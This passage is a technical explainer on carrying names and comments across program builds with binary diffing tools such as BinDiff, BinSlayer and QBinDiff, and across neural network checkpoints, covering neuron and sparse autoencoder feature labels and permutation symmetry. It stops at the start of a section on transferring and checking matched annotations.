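# Carrying annotations across program versions and across neural network checkpoints

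## What names and comments are attached to in programs and in neural networks

Reverse engineering software means working out how a finished program operates without its source code. Mechanistic interpretability researchers similarly try to explain what a trained neural network does by studying its parts. People in both fields work piece by piece and record what they learn in annotations, each of which has to be attached to some part of the program or network. A reverse engineer names a function or comments on an instruction, and an interpretability researcher writes a short description of a neuron or another unit in the network.

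The way annotations point into a program becomes a problem when a new version arrives. Ghidra is a free reverse-engineering suite from the US National Security Agency, and the *Version Tracking Introduction* in its manual describes the usual case. An analyst has found the areas of interest in a program and annotated them with comments, labels, data types and variable names. The developer then releases a version with bug fixes and modified features. Customers may already be running it, so the analyst has to move to it too, and starting from scratch would take a long time. Flake (2005), in *Compare, Port, Navigate*, described this as an imbalance of effort, because a developer can easily make a minor change and recompile, while the reverse engineer loses all results from the previous disassembly. Software vendors liked the imbalance because it gave their customers time to install a patch, and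 virus writers liked it because they could produce variants with little effort.

Neural networks also come in versions. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, over many small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A developer may later fine-tune a finished model by training it further on new data. Like the analyst, a researcher who has labelled thousands of units in one version must then work out which labels still apply in another, and to what.

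### Functions, blocks and addresses

A programmer writes source code as a set of functions, which are named pieces of code that other functions can call. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, describe five steps that turn source code into a working program: preprocessing, translation into an intermediate form, optimisation, generation of machine instructions, and linking, which joins the compiled pieces into one executable file. Each compiled version of the program is called a build.

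Compiled machine code keeps no explicit record of variable types, function boundaries, or loops as the programmer wrote them, because the processor doesn't need them. Many vendors then strip the file. Engel, Verbeek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* that an unstripped file still contains the names of internal functions and global variables, which many vendors don't want to publish.

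An analyst who receives a stripped file begins by disassembling it, which means translating its bytes back into readable instructions. This is difficult because bytes of data can look like instructions. *SoK* (Pang, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a study of nine open-source disassembly tools, distinguishes linear sweep, which reads a range of code from end to end, from recursive descent, which starts at a known point and follows the jumps. Linear sweep can mistake data for code, and recursive descent misses code that it cannot reach, so the tools add heuristics. To find where functions begin, a tool may use the targets of call instructions, records that the compiler left for handling errors, or typical opening sequences. The functions the analyst sees are therefore partly a reconstruction, even though every boundary was available when the developer built the program.

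An address is a numerical position within one build of a program. In a ten-instruction function printed by Engel and colleagues, the first instruction is the entry point, at address `0x4000` (the `0x` prefix marks a hexadecimal number), and the last is the return, at `0x4023`. The opening instructions look up a destination in a small table and jump there. The code at one destination, `0x4014`, sets the result to 0, and the code at the other, `0x401C`, sets it to 42. Both routes end at the return.

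The ten instructions form four basic blocks, starting at `0x4000`, `0x4014`, `0x401C` and `0x4023`. A basic block is a run of instructions with one entry and one exit, so the processor executes it straight through. The function's control flow graph has these blocks as nodes and the possible moves between them as arrows. This graph is a diamond, in which the opening block leads to either of two middle blocks and both lead to the return. The call graph has functions as nodes and calls as arrows. Flake described a program as a graph of graphs, a call graph in which every node has its own control flow graph. *CcNav* (2020) adds that if the developer has left debug information in the file, an analyst can also map instructions back to source code and see whether the compiler inlined a function, meaning it copied the function's body into a caller.

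### Activations, features and their labels

In a simple neural network, each layer takes in a vector $\mathbf{z}_\ell$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry:

$$\mathbf{z}_{\ell+1} = \sigma(W_\ell \mathbf{z}_\ell + \mathbf{b}_\ell)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output vector is the layer's activation for that input, and each entry belongs to one neuron. Language models contain layers of this kind, among others. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces one activation per token.

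Researchers often label neurons, the obvious parts of a neural network to annotate. Neuronpedia, a public database of units inside AI models, holds 8.6 million neurons from ten models with explanations from the research community, according to its *Introduction*. Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

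One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. It does this by giving each property its own combination of neurons, which corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. There are more directions than dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular, but the properties interfere little with each other as long as only a few are present at once.

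A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that researchers train afterwards to find those directions. It turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers into $m$ feature values, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$, and then rebuilds the activation from them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the encoder and the decoder as

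$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the feature values from going negative and helps to make most of them zero. Feature $i$ is active on an input when $f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0$. The $i$-th row of $W^{\text{enc}}$, together with the matching bias, supplies the rule for when the feature is active. The $i$-th column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Written out feature by feature, the decoder is a weighted sum:

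$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training looks for the weights that make the following loss small:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (x_k - \hat{x}_k)^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The sum over the activation's $n$ numbers is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, also written $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$. $S$ penalizes using many features at once, and the researcher sets its weight $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ makes the descriptions sparser but the reconstructions worse. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an additional term that some designs need, for example to revive features that have stopped activating. Other details vary between designs. Bricken and colleagues subtract the decoder's bias from the activation before encoding it, and TopK SAEs enforce sparsity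 by keeping only a fixed number of the largest feature values.

The full set of learned directions is the dictionary, and researchers choose its size too. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096. They took no firm position on whether a network fundamentally consists of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they leaned towards features having some existence beyond a single model. Either way, the dictionary is a separate file created after the network was trained, and the network runs without it.

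Training produces a row, a column and a bias for each feature, and the label is added later. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that the site's operators show a language model the passages on which a feature is most active and ask it what the feature is about. Users can vote on the answer, write their own explanation or leave comments, and some explanations have a score out of 100 based on a language model's judgments. On Neuronpedia, feature 15646 in one dictionary for layer 36 of Google DeepMind's language model Gemma-2-9B has the label "references to an API or its components", written by GPT-4o mini (an API is an interface through which one program uses another). The label is an inference from examples, much as an analyst's name for a function is an inference from code, so it can be wrong even before the model changes.

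### Three jobs of an identifier

Moving an annotation to a new version requires an identifier for the annotated thing. Identifiers have three easily confused uses: locating a unit within one version, re-finding its counterpart in another version, and delimiting, which means determining what counts as a unit, where it begins and ends, and how many there are. A page number locates a passage in one edition of a book, but it may well point to the wrong place in the next edition, and it doesn't show where the passage starts or stops.

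An address, like the page number, can change when something is inserted before it. Suppose the analyst has commented on the instruction at `0x4014` in the example above, which sets the result to 0. In the next release, the developer adds sixteen bytes of code to a function that the linker places earlier in the file, and everything after the added code moves sixteen bytes later. The example function now starts at `0x4010`. Its bytes can stay the same because its jump table moves with it and stores distances instead of absolute positions. But the commented instruction is now at `0x4024`, and `0x4014` holds an instruction from the function's opening block that loads the table's location. A tool that copied the comment by address would attach it to that instruction instead.

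Flake pointed out that adding a field to a data structure changes the offsets in every instruction that uses a later field, and that adding a few lines of code can lead the compiler to assign registers quite differently. Compilers also rearrange basic blocks, and the linker may put the compiled pieces in a different order. How quickly addresses become outdated depends on the program and how its developers release new versions.

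An address identifies an exact location within its own build, provided one knows which build that is. Developers of debugging tools had to deal with this because they often keep debug information in a separate file and must match it to the right executable. Fedora Project's *Add BuildID Support* (2007), a design by Roland McGrath for the Linux distribution, replaced a scheme that relied on file names and a weak checksum. The linker now writes a unique build ID into each executable, and the debug file carries the same ID. McGrath wanted the IDs to differ even between two programs whose stripped code is identical, so that each could be traced to its own source file and the comments in it. A build ID and an address together permanently identify a place in the old build, but they don't identify the corresponding place in a new one.

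An address alone doesn't show where a unit of a program begins or ends, since every byte has one, including bytes in the middle of an instruction. A function's entry point is also an address, and it too can change between builds, but it usually marks the start of a function that a programmer wrote, named and will probably keep in the next release. The new build therefore usually contains a correct match for the analyst to find. If the file still has its symbols, the function's name is often enough to find it. A stripped build lacks most of those names, though it keeps the names of functions imported from other libraries, so the analyst has to match functions by other evidence. Some functions have no clear match, because a compiler can inline a function or otherwise break the link between one function in the source and one in the build.

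Where code is stable across versions, the stability comes mostly from the functions and little from the numbers that locate them. In networks, stability depends on which unit carries the label and on what the developer did to the model.

Bricken and colleagues write `A/neurons/32` for one neuron in their model A, which has a single layer of neurons; in a deeper network the identifier also needs the layer. Fine-tuning starts from the saved weights and updates them in place. As long as the developer keeps the architecture, neuron 32 of a given layer stays at the same position and descends directly from the old neuron 32. Program addresses have no such guarantee of continuity across two builds. The architecture also fixes the number of neurons, so an annotator doesn't have to work out where one ends and the next begins. However, a neuron's meaning can change, because training may have altered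 its incoming weights, or those of earlier layers, so that it responds to something else. The identifier stays the same even then.

Retraining from scratch is different, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Two neurons are enough to show it. Let a network take two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ and compute

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = 2h_1 + 5h_2$$

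Neuron 1 deserves the label "the first input is larger". For the input $(4, 1)$ the neurons take the values 3 and 0, and the output is 6. Now swap the neurons, and swap their outgoing weights to match:

$$h_1' = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad h_2' = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y' = 5h_1' + 2h_2'$$

The same input gives neuron values of 0 and 3, and the output is again 6. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so testing their behaviour cannot reveal that the label on neuron 1 is now false and belongs on neuron 2.

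The same holds for a layer of any width. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the layer's contribution as a sum with one term per neuron, and the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. In matrix form, with $P$ a matrix that only reorders entries, the change is

$$W_\ell' = P W_\ell, \qquad \mathbf{b}_\ell' = P\mathbf{b}_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1}' = W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}$$

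where $P^{\top}$ undoes the reordering before the next layer uses the result. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, credit the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer with $d$ neurons has $d!$ equivalent orderings, and for a network with three layers of 512 neurons the total is a number of about 3,500 digits. Only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other random choices, decides which of these orderings a training run reaches. *Model Merging* (2026) draws the practical consequence: two independently trained models can compute essentially the same function while their weights lie far apart.

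Reordering a network's neurons, along with their weights, is much like linking a program's compiled pieces in a different order, which changes the addresses but not the behaviour. In both cases the units are intact and only their numbering has changed, so a good matching procedure could in principle restore every label. In ReLU networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged, so even the strength of a neuron's response is partly a matter of convention. Matching is harder between networks trained from different seeds, because they may not be reorderings of each other, and some neurons may then have no counterpart.

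A feature needs a longer identifier that gives the model, the layer, the dictionary and the index within the dictionary. Neuronpedia identifies the feature in the earlier example as `gemma-2-9b@36-gemmascope-res-16k:15646`, which combines the model's name, the dictionary's name and the index. The dictionary's name includes the layer because each SAE on Neuronpedia belongs to a single layer, according to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder*. Bricken and colleagues use strings such as `A/1/2357`, for model A, dictionary run 1 and feature 2357. They need the run number because they trained many dictionaries on the same layer, with different sizes and sparsity penalties, and feature 2357 in another run is a different feature.

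The dictionary thus has the role that the build ID has for an address. As long as researchers keep the same dictionary, the index identifies the feature exactly. They can even apply the old encoder to a fine-tuned model's activations and read off feature 15646, though they have to test whether its label still fits. The index no longer identifies the feature once they train a new dictionary. The features of an SAE, like the neurons in a layer, can be in any order, because reordering the encoder's rows and biases and the decoder's columns together leaves the loss unchanged. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) note in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that two runs might therefore produce the same dictionary under different indices.

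Matching would be enough for a relinked program, but not for features, because their boundaries are also in doubt. A programmer chooses the boundaries of functions and an architecture sets the number of neurons, but a feature's boundaries depend on a dictionary that someone trained with a particular size, penalty and seed. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and none of its members breaks down into smaller ones. Canonical features would give annotations fixed units to attach to in a network, as source functions do in a program, and any adequate dictionary would recover them. Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find such a set, partly because larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones. Changing only the seed can also yield substantially different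 features.

| Identifier | Locates a unit within one version | Finds it again in another version | Fixes what counts as a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Yes, given the build | No | No |
| Function's entry point | Yes, given the build | No, but the function usually has a counterpart to match | Usually, through the function in the source code |
| Neuron's layer and index, after fine-tuning | Yes | Yes by position, though the meaning may have changed | Yes, through the architecture |
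| Neuron's layer and index, after retraining | Yes | No, because the order is arbitrary | Yes, through the architecture |
| Feature's model, layer, dictionary and index | Yes | Only while researchers keep the same dictionary | Only relative to that dictionary |

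## How diffing tools match functions between two builds

A diffing tool disassembles two builds and proposes matches, which are pairs of functions that probably come from the same function in the source code. Names and comments can then be copied from each function in the old build to its match in the new one. Comparing the machine code byte by byte is a poor way to find these matches.

### Why byte comparison fails

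Lining up the two files from start to end doesn't work because the linker may reorder the functions. A tool can compare one function at a time, but even a function that nobody edited may have different bytes in the two builds. A call instruction usually stores the distance to the function it calls, so the caller's bytes change when the developer adds code between the two functions. In his 2005 talk, Flake pointed out that a tool would first have to mask every such offset and jump distance.

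Other differences survive the masking, including the changed register assignments mentioned earlier. The compiler may swap two instructions that don't depend on each other, or choose a different instruction for the same job. For example, `lea eax, [eax+10]` and `add eax, 10` both add ten to a register. The compiler can also invert a branch, so that the program jumps when a condition is false instead of true, and swap the two blocks after it. Flake noted that this can happen even in functions unrelated to the edit, because basic blocks elsewhere have changed size.

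Flake's *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects* (2004) cited an early tool by Todd Sabin that compared instructions directly. About 3–5% of all instructions differed between two versions of the same program. Many differences were irrelevant, but an analyst still had to look through them.

### Flake's structural matching

Flake's own method ignores nearly everything about the instructions and compares graphs. Compilers often rewrite instructions, but they mostly preserve which blocks lead to which and which functions call which. (Halvar Flake is an alias of Thomas Dullien, who developed the method with colleagues into BinDiff, a widely used diffing tool.)

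Deciding whether two graphs have the same structure can take very long, so Flake used a quick test that can only rule it out. Every function $f$ gets a signature of three counts,

$$s(f) = (\alpha, \beta, \gamma)$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of basic blocks, $\beta$ the number of edges between them, and $\gamma$ the number of calls to other functions. The diamond-shaped function described earlier has four blocks, four edges and no calls, which Flake's slides would write as 4::4::0. Before counting, his program merges blocks that a linker has split up and joined with an unconditional jump. He thought this was a specialty of Microsoft's linker.

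If two signatures differ, the graphs differ. If they agree, the functions may still be unrelated, so Flake accepted a match only when the signature occurs exactly once in each build. For a function $a$ in the old build and $b$ in the new one, the first round of matching is

$$p_1(a) = b \iff s(a) = s(b) \ \text{ and } \ |s^{-1}(s(a))| = |s^{-1}(s(b))| = 1$$

where $s^{-1}$ returns all the functions in a build that have a given signature.

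This rule works best for large functions. Small ones have few possible shapes and make few calls, so many of them share a signature. For each matched pair, Flake's program next applies the same uniqueness rule within the two small sets of functions that the pair calls, known as their callees. A signature that occurs forty times in a whole program may well occur only once among five callees. The program then repeats this step for the new matches until it has processed every matched pair.

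Flake's slides contain an example with thirteen functions in each build. Ten signatures occur exactly once in each build, so the first round matches ten functions. Of the three functions left in each build, two have the signature 2::2::1, and the third has 14::25::19 in the old build and 16::28::19 in the new one.

The call graph can separate the duplicates. Suppose that 12::19::7 calls one of the 2::2::1 functions and 22::36::4 calls the other. Among the callees of 12::19::7, the signature 2::2::1 then occurs once in each build, so the tool matches those two functions. It matches the other pair in the same way, using the callees of 22::36::4. If the same functions called both duplicates, the tool could not tell them apart by this rule. Functions can therefore go unmatched even when the two builds are identical. In *BinSlayer* (2013), Bourquin, King and Robbins compared a small program with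 itself by this method, and three of its functions went unmatched. Two of the three had the same signature. The third would have matched if the tool had repeated the first round on the unmatched functions.

The function 14::25::19 stays unmatched because its counts changed. It still makes nineteen calls, so it is probably the same function with a few blocks added. Flake found real cases of this in a Microsoft library for video calls. An update added a range check to three functions, and the signature of one went from 22::40::21 to 26::46::21. His program left all three unmatched, and he paired them by hand.

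This behaviour helps an analyst studying a security update, because the unmatched functions are the ones that changed. It hinders an analyst who wants to carry annotations over, because a name usually still fits a function that has gained a range check. Flake expected the two uses to eventually need separate matching rules, with looser rules for porting names.

He tested name porting on two Windows libraries. The program took 183 seconds to match 1,522 functions, or about 66%, between the versions of `wininet.dll` in Windows XP Service Pack 1 (2,310 functions) and Service Pack 2 (2,321 functions). It matched 100 functions between the versions of `msgsvc.dll` before and after a security update (134 and 129 functions), or 78% of those in the smaller file. Both libraries were difficult to match because aggressive optimisation at link time had broken up their code.

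These figures count matches, and Flake didn't report how many of them were correct. He did describe the method as free of false positives, meaning that he had found no unchanged function that the program marked as changed, except where an optimisation such as inlining changes a function's structure. Two unrelated functions can still be matched if they share a signature that no other function in either build has.

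Dullien and Rolles loosened the rule in *Graph-based comparison of Executable Objects* (2005). Their program treats the three counts as coordinates and picks the nearest signature, unless two or more tie for nearest. In the example, 14::25::19 is at a distance of $\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2 + 0^2} \approx 3.6$ from 16::28::19 and 9 from the next nearest, 18::32::23, so the program now matches the changed function correctly. However, a deleted function usually has a nearest neighbour too, so the program can match it wrongly.

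Dullien and Rolles searched among callers as well as callees, then applied the same procedure to the basic blocks of matched functions and to the instructions of matched blocks, so a comment in the middle of a function can be transferred too. They tried it on two variants of the Bagle trojan, one fully annotated and one untouched. The program matched all but six functions of the new variant and transferred all but 10 of the 1,524 comments in the matched functions. The variants were very similar, with only three functions changed significantly.

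### BinDiff's ordered attributes

BinDiff is now an open-source tool from Google. It no longer depends on a single signature. zynamics' *BinDiff Manual*, written by the team behind the tool, lists more than a dozen attributes of functions, ordered roughly from strong to weak evidence. (Ghidra has its own set of matchers, called correlators.) The main ones are these:

| Attribute | What two functions need to have in common | Match quality according to the manual |
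|---|---|---|
| Byte hash | Identical raw bytes | Very good |
| Name hash | The same real name, not one that the disassembler made up | Very good |
| Flow graph MD index | The same shape of control flow graph | Good |
| Prime product | The same instructions in any order | Good |
| Call graph MD index | The same structure of calls leading to them | Good |
| Address sequence | The same place in the order of addresses, among functions with equivalent structure | Poor |
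| String references | References to the same text strings | Medium |
| Loop count | The same number of loops | Poor |
| Call sequence | The same place in the order of calls made by a matched caller | Very poor |

The prime product, introduced by Dullien and Rolles, tests whether two functions contain the same instructions in a different order, without sorting them. The program assigns a different small prime to each mnemonic, the part of an instruction that names the operation, and multiplies the primes for all the instructions in a function. If `mov` is 3, `add` is 5 and `cmp` is 7, the sequence `mov, add, mov, cmp` has the product $3 \times 5 \times 3 \times 7 = 315$ in any order. No other combination of mnemonics gives 315, because prime factorisation is unique. For speed, Dullien and Rolles keep only the remainder after dividing by $2^{64}$, so different long sequences can occasionally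 give the same result. The product also ignores registers and constants, so changes in register allocation don't affect it.

The MD index condenses the shape of a graph into one number. Google's *graph_util.h*, a file in BinDiff's source code, first calculates a value for every edge. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ it is

$$\text{MD}(u \to v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\text{in}(u) + \sqrt{3}\,\text{out}(u) + \sqrt{5}\,\text{in}(v) + \sqrt{7}\,\text{out}(v) + \sqrt{11}\,\ell(u) + \sqrt{13}\,\ell(v)}$$

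Here $\text{in}$ and $\text{out}$ are the numbers of edges that enter and leave a node, and $\ell$ is the node's level, its distance in steps from the entry. The index of the whole graph is the sum over all its edges. The square roots of primes ensure that no two different sets of six whole-number counts give the same denominator. BinDiff can also count levels upwards from the exits, which gives a second index.

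The MD index can distinguish some functions that have the same Flake triple. The diamond has two edges from the entry to the middle blocks, each with the value 0.0837, and two from the middle blocks to the return, each with 0.0551, so its MD index is 0.278. A function with a single loop can also have four blocks and four edges: an entry block leads to a block that tests a condition, which leads to either an exit or a loop body that returns to the test. If this function makes no calls, its triple is also 4::4::0, but its MD index is 0.208, so BinDiff can tell the two functions apart. Functions with identical graphs still have the same index, even if their instructions are very different.

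BinDiff starts with the strongest attribute and calculates it for all the functions in both builds. If a value occurs once in each build, the two functions match. If a value occurs in only one build, the functions with that value stay unmatched for now. When several functions in both builds share a value, BinDiff tries the next attribute on those functions alone, and continues until it finds a unique match or runs out of attributes. This is called a "drill down" in the manual. Suppose each build has five diamond-shaped functions, all with the index 0.278. The prime product may separate three of them, and an error message that only one function refers to may separate the last two.

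After each new match, BinDiff tries to match the callers and callees of the two functions. It also matches their basic blocks, then tries to match the functions that the matched blocks call. After that, it returns to the functions that are still unmatched and tries the next attribute.

The order of the matching steps matters because weak evidence is only useful within a small set of functions. If BinDiff has already matched a caller correctly, the third call in the old build is quite likely to be the third call in the new one, but call order would be useless for matching functions across a whole program. Addresses change between builds, but the order of functions often stays the same, so BinDiff may pair functions by address order if they have equivalent structure and each build has the same number of them.

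### Similarity and confidence

BinDiff gives each match two scores between 0 and 1. The similarity of two functions is approximately

$$\text{similarity} = C \times (0.25\,E + 0.15\,B + 0.10\,I + 0.50\,M)$$

where $E$, $B$ and $I$ are the shares of edges, basic blocks and instructions that BinDiff could match inside the two functions, $M$ reflects how close their flow graph MD indices are, and $C$ is the confidence. For two whole programs, the weights are 35% for edges, 25% for basic blocks, 10% each for functions and instructions, and 20% for the call graph MD index. BinDiff leaves library functions out of these counts, because otherwise two unrelated programs built with the same library would look similar.

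The confidence score BinDiff gives a match depends on which attributes it used to find it. Each attribute has a preset value in a configuration file, and BinDiff averages the values of the attributes it used. An S-shaped function then adjusts the average to limit the effect of a few unusually weak or strong block matches on a function's score.

The scores differ because two functions can look alike without there being much reason to pair them. For example, two single-block functions may have the same few mnemonics, but BinDiff may have paired them only because their callers matched and each is the third function its caller calls. Their overlap is complete, but the confidence is low. When a developer has rewritten most of a function's body but kept its name, the overlap is low and the confidence is high. Since BinDiff multiplies by $C$, weak evidence also lowers the displayed similarity.

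Neither score is the probability that a match is correct. The confidence values are settings that users can edit, and the manual gives no measured error rate for them. Two functions can also have a similarity of 1 when their code differs, because BinDiff compares mnemonics and ignores constants and other operands. If a developer enlarges a buffer from 64 to 128 bytes, the function can still score 1, and a comment that gives the old size would be wrong in the new build.

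### Choosing all the matches together

BinDiff is a greedy method that accepts matches one at a time and uses them to find more. Bourquin and colleagues found that its matches were usually accurate but that it often left conspicuously similar functions unmatched. Another approach is to score every possible pair first, then choose the one-to-one assignment with the best total score. This is called the assignment problem, and the classic example is giving each worker one task at the lowest total cost. The Hungarian algorithm finds the optimal solution in time that grows with the cube of the number of items.

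BinSlayer, the program by Bourquin and colleagues, first runs the BinDiff algorithm and then gives the leftovers to the Hungarian algorithm. The cost of pairing function $i$ with function $j$ is the difference between their triples:

$$c_{ij} = |\alpha_i - \alpha'_j| + |\beta_i - \beta'_j| + |\gamma_i - \gamma'_j|$$

Suppose the old build has two leftover functions, 5::6::2 and 7::9::2, and the developer removes one optional block and two edges from each. They become 4::4::2 and 6::7::2, and the costs are:

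| | New 4::4::2 | New 6::7::2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old 5::6::2 | 3 | 2 |
| Old 7::9::2 | 8 | 3 |

A greedy method that matches the closest pair first would match 5::6::2 with 6::7::2, at a distance of 2. That leaves a pair at a distance of 8, and both matches are wrong. The Hungarian algorithm minimizes the total distance, so it chooses the correct assignment, which has a total of 6 instead of 10.

Some leftover functions have no counterpart, so BinSlayer sets a penalty for deleting or inserting a function, equal to the sum of its three counts. The penalty for pairing two functions is the difference between their counts, which is never larger than the penalty for deleting one and inserting the other. As a result, the Hungarian algorithm tends to pair functions that have nothing in common. Bourquin and colleagues added a validator to catch these errors. It runs the BinDiff algorithm on the basic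 blocks of each proposed pair. If too few match, it rejects the pair, doubles its penalty and runs the Hungarian algorithm again.

The BinSlayer paper tested the tool on eight Unix utilities, including `ls` and `cp`, comparing versions 6.10 and 8.15 with version 8.19. Function names were used to check the matches. The combined method found more correct matches than the BinDiff algorithm alone, and the proportional gain was larger for the older version. The paper shows the gains in bar charts and gives no percentages. The Hungarian algorithm also added incorrect matches, and the validator removed only some of them. The baseline was the paper's own implementation of BinDiff, which used only a few attributes, so the gain over the full tool might have been smaller.

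BinSlayer's costs count a function's calls but don't consider where the calls go. Two functions can form a cheap pair even though their callees all have partners elsewhere. Mengin and Rossi (2021), in *Binary Diffing as a Network Alignment Problem via Belief Propagation*, include the call graph in the quantity to be maximised. Let $x_{ii'}$ be 1 if function $i$ in the old build is matched with $i'$ in the new one and 0 otherwise, and let $s_{ii'}$ be the similarity of the two functions. With the default settings, their program QBinDiff looks for the one-to-one assignment that maximises

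$$w \sum_{i,i'} s_{ii'}\,x_{ii'} \;+\; (1-w) \sum_{\substack{i \text{ calls } j \\ i' \text{ calls } j'}} x_{ii'}\,x_{jj'}$$

The second sum counts the calls that the assignment preserves, which are those where the caller's match calls the callee's match in the new build. If $w = 1$, the calls don't matter and the Hungarian algorithm can solve the problem. If $w = 0$, only the calls matter. The default $w$ is 0.75.

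Computing an exact solution is infeasible for programs of realistic size, so QBinDiff approximates it with max-product belief propagation. It assigns a score to every candidate pair of functions and updates the scores over many rounds. Two pairs lower each other's scores if they share a function, and raise them if the functions in one pair call those in the other. QBinDiff then solves an ordinary assignment problem with the final scores.

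Mengin and Rossi compared all pairs of versions of three open-source libraries, which made 817 comparisons. They compiled every version with the same compiler and settings, stripped it, and determined the correct matches from names, source code and change logs. The table shows recall, the share of correct matches that each method found. All the methods except BinDiff use the same similarity measure here, so differences in recall among them come from the matching procedure.

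| Library | Average number of functions | Functions with a counterpart | BinDiff | Assignment by similarity alone | Greedy search along calls | QBinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | 153 | 96% | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Libsodium | 589 | 79% | 0.869 | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.880 |
| OpenSSL | 3,473 | 72% | 0.681 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.783 |

Choosing all the matches together by similarity alone did worse than BinDiff on the two larger libraries. The clear improvement on OpenSSL came from optimising similarity and calls at the same time. All the methods did nearly equally well on close versions, and QBinDiff's advantage grew as the versions moved apart. But QBinDiff was much slower, averaging about five minutes per OpenSSL comparison, compared with about four seconds for BinDiff.

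Between consecutive versions, 94–99% of functions had a counterpart, depending on the library. The lower percentages in the table are averages over all pairs of versions, including ones many releases apart. Matching is therefore easier each time for an analyst who moves the annotations at every release than for one who skips several.

A wrong name can mislead an analyst more than a missing one, so precision matters for annotations as well as recall. In these tests, QBinDiff had to match as many functions as possible, even if some had no counterpart. On Libsodium, 72% of its matches were correct, compared with 75% for BinDiff, which leaves doubtful functions unmatched. QBinDiff's similarity measure includes a small bonus for functions at a similar place in the address order. This probably helps more when one compiler with fixed settings built every version, as in these tests. Quarkslab, which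 maintains QBinDiff, describes it as an experimental tool for expert users.

### Changed compiler settings and learned similarity

Structural matching is harder when the two builds use different compiler settings. *Match & Mend* (2025), which uses the BinDiff algorithm to patch old library code, found that BinDiff works well in most cases but can perform poorly when optimisation settings differ significantly, for example because the compiler has inlined functions or unrolled loops. *Revisiting Optimization Resilience Claims in Binary Diffing Tools* isolated a smaller change, peephole optimisation, in which a compiler replaces a short run of instructions with a more efficient equivalent. It found that no existing tool that compares basic blocks could handle all the resulting changes.

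A tool can undo some of the differences before matching. *ReGraph* (2025) translates both programs into a common intermediate language and optimises them again in the same way. In a test on one example program, this raised BinDiff's similarity scores for the same function by an average of 74% across different optimisation levels and processor types. Higher scores for true pairs help only if scores for false pairs rise less, which the test didn't measure. *ReGraph* reports that BinDiff performs very poorly when one file is stripped and the other isn't. *SigmaDiff* (2024) compares decompiled code, a reconstruction that resembles source code, and reports better accuracy than both hand-designed and learned methods.

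Learned methods train a neural network to turn each function into an embedding, a vector of numbers. Training on pairs of functions labeled "same" or "different" brings the vectors for different compiled forms of one source function close together. A tool can then compare two functions by the distance between their vectors, without anyone having to decide which attributes matter.

But a good similarity model doesn't necessarily produce good matches. Mengin and Rossi trained one called Gemini on functions from their three libraries. It reached an AUC of 0.968, meaning a random true pair scored higher than a random false pair 96.8% of the time. At that rate, in a program with 3,473 functions, about 110 wrong candidates would still score above the right one on average. When they assigned functions by Gemini's scores alone, recall on OpenSSL was 0.467, compared with 0.670 for their simple measure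 based on counts. Gemini recognised near-identical functions very well but gave low scores to many true pairs that had changed between versions. This may be partly because its training data labelled similar functions as different if their names differed.

Recent models are better, but their results depend heavily on the test dataset. *EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine models on five datasets. The AUC was generally 10–20% lower on firmware and 5–10% lower on obfuscated code than on ordinary open-source programs compiled in different ways. It was 20–30% lower on programming-contest solutions that different people had written for the same task. HermesSim, the best model on the other four datasets, did worse than half of the models on the contest solutions.

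The contest result matters less for moving annotations, since the next build normally descends from the same source code. The drop on firmware is more relevant, because analysts often have to follow a device's firmware through many updates. Fan and colleagues also left functions with fewer than five basic blocks out of their test pairs, to ensure the rest were complex enough. That rule would have excluded the four-block diamond, and Flake's signatures had the most trouble telling apart small functions like it.

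## How matched names and comments are transferred and checked

Before a tool can transfer annotations between two matched functions, someone has to decide whether to trust the match. The tool then has to find the right place in the new function for each name and comment. Some tools do all of this with one command. Ghidra's Version Tracking tool does it in separate steps, which makes it easier to see where errors occur.

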